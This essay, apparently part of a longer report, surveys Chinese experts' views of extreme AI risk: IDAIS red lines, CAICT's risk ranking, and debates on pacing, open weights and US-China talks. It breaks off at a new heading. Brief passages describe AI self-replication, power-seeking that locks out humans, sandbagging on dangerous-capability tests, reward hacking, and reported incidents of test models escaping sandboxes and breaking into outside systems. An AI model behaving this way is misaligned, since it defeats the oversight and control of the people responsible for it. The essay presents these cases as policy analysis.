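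The signatories wanted governments to make developers register advanced systems and submit to audits. They also called for international coordination and procedures for shutting down a dangerous system immediately. Four of the 19 signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI.

This statement was much stronger than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments, including China's, signed at the summit itself. *The State of AI Safety in China* summarises the declaration as calling for an "inclusive global dialogue" and more research on frontier AI safety. A government could sign it without believing that AI could end humanity.

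Some of the same people also wrote a paper that month, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". Its Chinese authors were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. Co-writing a paper is slightly better evidence of considered agreement than signing a letter, because co-authors have to defend an argument as well as a list of demands.

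### How much money for safety?

Both the paper and the first IDAIS statement asked developers to spend about a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a figure that some press reports gave as 30 per cent. Chinese experts then discussed minimum spending on safety. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Beijing start-up 01.AI, reportedly supported a share of 10 to 20 per cent, as did Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang.

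A company with a research budget of $300 million would spend $100 million on risks if the required share were a third, and $30 million to $60 million if it were 10 to 20 per cent. Under Huang Tiejun's demand for equal spending on risks and development, it would spend $150 million. All these proposals would set a fixed minimum, but the highest is five times the lowest.

Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang had both signed the statement that called for a third. They may have thought a third was the right amount and the lower range was what companies might accept, or they may have liked the statement's general direction without caring much about the number. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer supports any one clause.

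The percentages also mean little without a definition of safety spending. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that the Chinese company Ant Group claimed to devote a substantial share of its AI research resources to ethics, which doesn't necessarily mean research on catastrophic risk. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese developer could perhaps meet a target largely with data protection and filters for forbidden content. A Western developer could similarly count all the work that makes its product follow instructions better.

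### The five red lines

IDAIS met next in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, and its participants proposed limits on what AI systems should be able to do. They wrote, as Silicon UK reported, that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The wording of the limits appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. There are five, and the signatories said that the list was not exhaustive:

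- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a company gives a coding assistant access to its cloud account to fix a fault, and the assistant rents another server, copies itself there and starts the copy running. It has crossed the line. It would also cross it by building a different system as capable as itself.
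- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A program that manages a firm's purchases would cross this line if it gave itself control of the payroll and then changed the passwords so that nobody could take that control back.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A model would cross this line if it guided someone with no laboratory training through the production of a nerve agent and corrected the mistakes along the way.
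- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks by itself. A system that received only a hospital's name, and then found a flaw in its network, broke in and locked the patient records, would cross the line. One that explained a known flaw to a student would not.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines. The obvious example is "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test of its knowledge of dangerous viruses and deliberately answers badly, so that the testers pass it as harmless. A chatbot that invents a book title has made a false statement but has not crossed this line.

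Some of the red lines limit what a system is able to do, but the one on power-seeking limits its behavior. A limit on ability is stricter, because testers can find a breach before anyone gets hurt, but it would also forbid a well-behaved system that could copy itself but doesn't. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, since an AI system that earns money for its owner gains influence in a sense, and a search engine already gives a little help to people who want to make poisons.

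The word "assistance" in the replication line could cause companies the most difficulty. If developers automate their research so that AI systems do all the work of building each new model and people only approve it, they would not satisfy the text. This is no longer a remote possibility. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that AI developers and corporate leaders wrote in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research".

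Thirteen of the 24 signatories in Beijing were from China, the highest proportion at any IDAIS meeting with a published list. They included Huang Tiejun, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and several people from companies. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the IDAIS organisers. Officials can express enthusiasm out of politeness, without committing to anything. *The State of AI Safety in China* records that Premier Li Qiang had already spoken at Davos in January about red lines that AI must not cross.

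Chinese research has clearer parallels to the red lines. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 sets its own red lines, which cover most of the Beijing list. But foreign companies' safety frameworks address many of the same dangers and may have influenced it just as much.

### From a future danger to a present one

At its September 2024 meeting in Venice, IDAIS took up the problem of how to tell whether a rival has crossed a red line, since a red line is of little use without a way to check. The participants called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it no matter who pays, as with the early detection of epidemics. Countries tend to underfund such goods because each hopes that others will provide them.

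IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states for emergency preparedness, a "safety assurance framework" and research into independent verification. Under the framework, developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. A regulator could then stop a model without having to show that it was dangerous, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggests enforcing common standards by letting companies sell in a market only if they comply. Eleven of the 31 listed signatories were from China, including Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

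The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception. Participants wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The change matters because readers can check claims about existing systems, and the signatories cited examples. But such examples come mostly from tests, and a system that evades control in a test might not be able to outside one.

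The Shanghai signatories called on developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour and monitor them both before and after release. They called on countries to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. They also called on researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections to a finished model. Fifteen of the 32 signatories were from China, including Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who worked at CAICT, an organisation that answers to the Chinese state.

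### Wider appeals in late 2025

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* lists Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun as signatories of both this appeal and an earlier text on red lines. Zeng Yi also wrote in support of the appeal. The organisers did not specify the red lines, which made the appeal easier to sign than the Beijing text but harder to put into practice. Less than three months before the deadline, the main American developers had signed only a voluntary accord with the White House, and that accord has no formal means of enforcement.

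In October 2025, more than 1,000 experts and public figures went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Unlike a pause with an end date or a red line against a particular ability or action, this ban would last until both conditions were met. Someone could consistently support the Beijing red lines but reject the ban, for instance because they thought a system far more intelligent than people might still stay within those lines. Zeng said in April 2026 that nobody yet had evidence or a method for keeping superintelligence safe enough, which is close to the ban's scientific condition.

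### London, 2026

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement, unlike the others, is mostly about misuse. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published it in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that, on current trends, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought that some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole.

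They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that over two years, leading AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing experimental protocols and solving laboratory problems. Controlled studies had also found that the systems gave people substantial help with virology protocols beyond what the internet alone provided. Help with a protocol falls short of help with building a weapon, but it is close to what the Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid two years earlier.

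The London demands are the most detailed in the series. For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to write these into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. Developers would also give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. For biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and tiered oversight like the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

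The signatories thought delays were especially important for open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can copy the model and its release can't be undone. They also recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Following this advice would be hard on Chinese companies such as DeepSeek that have built their reputations on open models. The signatories also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

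Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. The declaration mentions loss of control only as one of the "risks ahead", but events soon made that order look doubtful. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that they did so after a series of incidents in which models under test had escaped from poorly sealed environments and broken into outside systems. These incidents did not require a terrorist, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who did not sign, blamed them on bad engineering.

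Some joint work now takes the form of research agendas. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research area. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the institute, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, so ideas from IDAIS can reach official bodies without a treaty.

In April 2026, China's own scientific societies issued an initiative on AI governance. According to China Daily, it called for the common well-being of humanity to guide research and for respect for countries' different histories, cultures and social systems. Far more Chinese scientists could accept this language than would accept the Beijing red lines, but a tester could not use it to decide whether a model was safe to release.

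### Who signs

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings, most with their posts. The table counts people who work in mainland China, whatever their nationality, so it leaves out a Chinese doctoral student in Zurich. The figures for the extinction statement were reported at its launch.

| Text | Date | From China | All signatories | Chinese share |
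|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 3 | over 370 | under 1% |
| IDAIS, Oxford | October 2023 | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | 13 | 24 | 54% |
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | 11 | 31 | 35% |
| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | 15 | 32 | 47% |

The counts may be off by a name or two; for example, another IDAIS list includes Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory in Venice. Even so, the two meetings in China have the highest shares of Chinese signatories, which suggests that location and hosts affect the numbers more than any change of opinion does. The Shanghai list includes nobody from BAAI, which had three signatories in Beijing, but it includes several people from the two Shanghai institutes that helped host the meeting.

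The 43 Chinese signatures at these four meetings came from only 25 people, and six of them (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu and Xue) provided 19. Yao, Zeng, Fu and Xue also helped create CnAISDA. The Venice agenda included early warning thresholds and safety institutes, and five months later CnAISDA launched with a call for such thresholds. The group is small, but its members advise the government, and positions they agree on with foreign experts can later appear in the work of Chinese institutions.

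These lists don't show what the average Chinese AI researcher thinks. Zhang Bo, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning have publicly warned of catastrophe but appear on none of the four. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, and two researchers from his laboratory signed, but his name is not on the list. He may have disagreed with part of the statement, or thought it unwise to sign as head of a government-backed laboratory.

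Company staff are a minority of the signatories. Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun, signed in Shanghai. Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, signed in both cities. The lists name individuals, not firms, so a chief executive's signature does not commit his company.

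Nobody on the four lists gives DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Moonshot AI as a current employer, although Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu. The lists also include only one employee of Anthropic and none of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the gap is not unique to China. However, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, while TechNode's count at the statement's launch included no executive of a Chinese company.

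## Where do Chinese experts disagree with each other and with Western experts?

Gao Wen, who raised the possibility of human extinction in Party newspapers in 2023, told a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026 that "Development is paramount". According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he was responding to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who wanted to slow the most advanced AI work. His two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that AI might one day end humanity and still oppose slowing it down now. Chinese sceptics tend to think that a catastrophe is remote, though they seldom call it impossible, or that the state could stop it, that falling behind would be worse, or that Americans exaggerate the danger for their own benefit.

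### "Not soon"

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, set out the case for treating loss of control as remote in a 58-page report in November 2025. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translated part of it for his newsletter ChinAI, notes that its four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Officials are therefore likely to take it more seriously than one professor's speech. The authors ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises the ranking:

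| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no examples given) | Serious and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or with limited reach | Little threat so far |

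CAICT therefore ranks a chatbot that leaks customers' data above the loss of human control over AGI, although it thinks the latter would be much more severe. This order is defensible because regulators have limited staff, leaks already happen, and rules for a technology that nobody has built may address the wrong problem. CAICT also had more urgent results to deal with. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that non-experts could get working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

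Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua, gave a similar explanation for why the Chinese industry isn't interested in talk of catastrophe. Minval Politika quotes him as saying that people there still think AI is at a very early stage and focus on capabilities and innovation.

However, CAICT largely counts the same fact twice when it considers both low maturity and low near-term likelihood, because a technology that doesn't exist yet can't do harm soon. Near-term likelihood is also a poor guide if safeguards take a long time to develop. Zeng Yi thinks it may take decades to find reasons for a superintelligence to protect people. If so, a regulator who waits until the danger is close will start too late.

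*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the American congressman Don Beyer making the opposite argument to CAICT's, that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end is too much to ignore. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people amounts to an expected one million deaths, far more harm than any data leak would do. But nobody knows whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the expected toll is a single death. This uncertainty is the best defence of CAICT's position, and it may be why its report still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

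Some Chinese experts want more than monitoring. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that China cannot develop AI first and regulate it later. He proposes a legal "safety valve" that, under strict conditions, would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology. He cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, but admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

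Zeng also disagreed with CAICT's priorities. The month CAICT published its report, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's main AI regulator organises. They called for international emergency procedures that could halt risky experiments and stop the use of dangerous models. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so experts seem to have raised the subject with little help from politicians.

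CAICT's estimate may be out of date. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, said at the Hong Kong forum that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. CAICT's tests might not reveal such a change. Ding found that CAICT's safety benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or false statements that models present as fact.

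### "The state can shut it down"

Lily Kuo writes in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that in Beijing, the answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Minval Politika's summary of the article quotes a woman it does not name as saying that the authorities could instantly cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones, and asking how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat to it. She may have been describing officials' attitudes more than her own. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, made a related argument in Hong Kong, calling AI an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force.

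The Chinese state has used some of this power before. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that while regulators wrote standards in 2023, they kept Chinese companies from launching rivals to ChatGPT for about six months. The host spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and spoke to researchers and company leaders, whom he agreed not to name. He came away thinking that officials believed they could recall even a model that anyone can download, by pressing cloud companies to drop it, removing it from Chinese sites and using electricity records to find people running it secretly.

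But holding back a company's product is easier than stopping a system that has escaped. A government can reach a company's managers, but copies of an escaped model may be running on foreign servers, and the host doubts that any other government could recall them as China might. If a model helped someone abroad make a pathogen, it could still cause an epidemic in China.

The authorities would also have to notice the danger in time. Xue warned in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a leading model will cross its limits. If hospitals and banks depended on that model, switching it off would also cause harm, and officials might hesitate. Zhou's safety valve would settle who had the authority to act, but it wouldn't solve these problems.

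### "Falling behind is worse"

Gao argued in Hong Kong that regulators should focus on making AI trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He offered civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

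The argument for this position is that slowing down would certainly deprive people of medicine and income, while the benefit depends on a danger that may never arise. A country that slows down alone also loses influence over those that don't. American politicians make a similar argument. According to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, House speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China.

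Gong's comparison with aviation supports his position less than he suggests. Regulators, not the market, approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. They also learn from crashes. Incident reporting would similarly help with ordinary AI failures, but people might not survive a loss of control over AI to learn from it. Gao's narrower limits also depend on someone being able to tell which systems can rewrite their goals, and Xue thinks companies may lack that kind of knowledge.

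*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by Concordia AI in AI Safety in China, summarises articles by two Chinese specialists in international relations who object to the AI race itself. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that talk of an "AI race" gives China and the US incentives to neglect safety and makes them trust each other less. She fears that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks that the harder each side pursues security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Their arguments suggest that getting ahead wouldn't make China safe, though they don't show that it could safely slow down alone.

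### "The warnings serve American interests"

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 seems to have drawn little public comment from named Chinese experts. The state newspaper China Daily reacted in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it. The newspaper called this a "coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it alleged that the aims were to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

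Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that leading companies want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, but he expected none of them to slow down themselves. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Neither man is an AI researcher, and a nationalist state newspaper chose to quote them, so their remarks are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think.

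But parts of Amodei's essay support their suspicion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He also called for stricter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that Amodei wanted China to fall further behind so that the United States would have time to be careful.

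Amodei's motives do not determine whether AI is dangerous, and Zeng and Gao were warning of extinction well before he wrote his essay. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that China's official safety framework raised recursive self-improvement on the same day that China Daily published its attack. According to CNA, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. His organisation promotes cooperation between the two countries, so he has some reason to stress what they share. Ma's prediction was wrong if Amodei and Altman are telling the truth. Both said by December that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had been a real competitive disadvantage.

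Liang Fang, who works on AI safety at Concordia AI, attributes Chinese calm about AI to culture. According to Minval Politika, she says Chinese culture treats people and everything they make as part of nature, so technology seems more like a companion than a destroyer. This might explain differences in tone, but it can't explain why Andrew Yao talks about humanity being eliminated or why the French-born computer scientist Yann LeCun dismisses such talk.

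### What the laboratories think

The people building China's most capable models seem to worry less than the scientists who warn about AI risk. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts discussions at and around the Shanghai conference that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of its own. Developers already found the rules burdensome. They paid fairly little attention to biological, chemical and similar misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

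Graylin also found that these laboratories define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", which may partly explain their calm. Such a system is less alarming than the new species Yao describes, so Chinese and American engineers may disagree about the danger of AGI because they use the term for different systems.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and was more optimistic. He thought China's safety community now deserved to be taken seriously, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun to treat safety as an engineering problem requiring testing throughout a model's life. The two accounts mostly concern different groups, since Graylin described commercial developers and Triolo wrote largely about state-backed institutes and universities. Triolo conceded there was little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release.

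Chinese companies have also been slow to keep their promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance was uneven elsewhere too. DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry's pledge of December 2024 but was not among the signatories of a slightly expanded version in July 2025. A year later, The Cognitive Revolution reported that five of ten Chinese developers published safety evaluations.

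The podcast's host suspects that Chinese companies think setting standards is the government's job and that publishing their own would be overstepping. If he is right, the missing documents are only weak evidence that the companies are indifferent. But the government's rules would then need to cover catastrophic risk, and Graylin's contacts said that regulators still cared mainly about information security and political content.

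American companies also differ widely. The host says that OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest safeguards, and that without them most of the gap between the two countries disappears. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which is a reason for caution, but he cites two other sources for the same ranking: Concordia AI's comparison of 47 models and work by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI on how easily people can get around models' safeguards.

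Signs of change appeared in autumn 2026. The September and October headlines of AI Safety in China mention a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyberattacks by Moonshot AI's model Kimi. DeepSeek was working on "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Most of these steps deal with misuse or reliability. In May, Concordia AI had found that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control stagnated.

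Chinese researchers may also express their worries differently. The host asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether his colleagues compared their "p(doom)" (their personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe) over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. Westerners who look for such estimates in China and don't find them could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers there are unconcerned.

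### Would slowing down help?

Western experts disagree about pacing too. Amodei, Altman and Musk support it in some form, while Johnson rejects a moratorium and thinks companies can regulate themselves. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke is hard to place on either side. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), she resists "cult-like deference" to all-powerful computers, yet wants both countries to slow the race and let their companies share safety information directly.

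Not all Chinese experts reject the idea. Zeng and Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 pause letter, and Zhou Hui wants the government to be able to suspend dangerous work. Gao is also closer to Amodei than the headlines about the Hong Kong forum suggest. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals. Both would limit systems that change themselves, or their successors, in ways people might not foresee. They disagree over whether progress in general should slow down and whether China should accept a plan designed to keep it behind.

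ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes many Americans' fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely by learning from released models and proven methods. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

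Such estimates may not reassure anyone. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because people who fear losing a race will always find some Chinese advantage to worry about. Some measures make this easier by showing a small gap. Global Times prefers one from Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent.

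### Open weights

Experts also disagree about open-weight models, which nobody can reliably recall once they are released. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials in Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open release spreads Chinese technology and wins goodwill abroad. According to the Straits Times, Chinese developers also promote it on safety grounds, because defenders can inspect a model and adapt it to their needs. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo, reports a good example from July 2026, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack involving OpenAI's systems after a closed American model had refused to help.

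American safety researchers tend to ask what the worst person in the world could do with such a model. By contrast, according to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese regulation applies to the services that companies build on models, partly because the largest models are too big for an individual to run at home. That approach is reasonable for protecting a vulnerable teenager from a chatbot, but much less so for stopping a terrorist group that can afford to rent servers.

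Several Chinese experts see that problem. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London declaration, which calls for delaying dangerous open models. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that people can strip the safeguards from a model and use it to reconstruct dangerous biological material. CAICT's report says open-source tools make misuse easier, and cites a hacking tool that takes less than five minutes to set up. Ding says specialists found this tool technically unimpressive.

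Chinese companies choose between open and closed models partly on commercial grounds. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's researchers preferred open models, while its marketing staff wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. The government may soon limit this choice. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may regulate models by level of risk. By the end of October 2026, China had introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's headline said they were not the end of open weights.

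Americans are also divided on this. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models and that American technology companies, large and small, protested. In Europe, too, governments promote openness while some researchers worry about the risks. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that policymakers have largely failed to address these risks and that they will grow as open models improve.

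### Chips, tests and talks

Several people in Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American export controls on chips make AI more dangerous. They argued that testing a model takes computing power, so laboratories that are short of chips will test less, and that Americans would let China have more chips if they cared about safety. The claim about testing is plausible, but the conclusion assumes that laboratories would use extra chips for safety tests. Graylin found that these laboratories treat safety as compliance, which gives little reason to expect this, and they might use most of the extra chips to build stronger models.

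McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He says only maximum pressure through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, will change its calculations. His suspicion resembles that of Chinese commentators who accuse Americans of using safety to protect their lead. But Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* also quotes him as saying that a terrorist's biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that addressing such risks will eventually require cooperation.

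American restrictions can also obstruct safety work more directly. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, which hosts many meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, on its Entity List of organisations that Americans may not trade with. The list does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers points out that in a technical field it is unclear exactly what is restricted, which will probably discourage people from meeting.

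Experts agree more on shared tests than on pacing or chips. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another proposal would have countries recognise each other's tests and use common terms for incidents. Its supporters cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies reduce the risk of collisions even though they didn't trust each other. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

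China and the United States would have to agree on what to test before they could use common tests. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese law, policy and values. The two countries also supervise developers differently. Amodei wants independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this and relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

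Chinese experts cautiously welcomed Xi and Trump's agreement in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow topics, such as exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the two countries' earlier agreement that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Cai wanted to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept rules the United States had defined alone. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Fudan University (2026) judged long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

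These scholars are more willing to discuss loss of control than Graylin's contacts were. He thinks Chinese regulators are unlikely to accept proposals about it, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists has a better chance. This may be because scholars of diplomacy look for subjects that two governments could discuss, while regulators and companies think about the rules they already have.

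After their September summit, the two governments announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, but by December its status was unclear. Gong said in Hong Kong that the two countries should make it work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. He had just rejected the American call to slow down, so opposing a slowdown does not necessarily mean opposing cooperation.

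### What a comparison of statements can show

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin made one of the few direct comparisons of Chinese and American opinion on extreme AI risk. They began their Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, and took further keywords from the results, such as the Chinese terms for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior academics who might advise officials. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. The American search was similar but focused on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

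They found that people in both countries had expressed concern about AGI, AI systems that escape human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. One of their Chinese examples is a 2020 warning by the cybersecurity expert Fang Binxing that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". The main difference they saw was that Chinese texts also discussed content that violated socialist values. They also noted that China had not yet announced plans for a formal AI safety institute, a gap that CnAISDA partly filled in February 2025.

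The study shows that influential people in both countries had voiced these fears, but not how common the fears were. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over whether those risks were plausible. If 20 out of 1,000 prominent experts were worried in one country and 500 out of 1,000 in another, a researcher who wanted five worried quotations from each would find them easily, and the two countries would look the same. Wasil and Durgin describe their method as subjective and their findings as illustrative. They call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an "influential minority", though their search could not measure the size of that minority.

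The Chinese and American statements also come from different kinds of sources. Of the seven Chinese statements on safety that the study prints, three come from a single technical standard and four from academics. Three of the five American ones come from politicians, and another comes from Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada but had testified to the US Senate. Comparing the two lists therefore partly means comparing academics with politicians.

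## What do surveys of AI researchers show about China and other countries?

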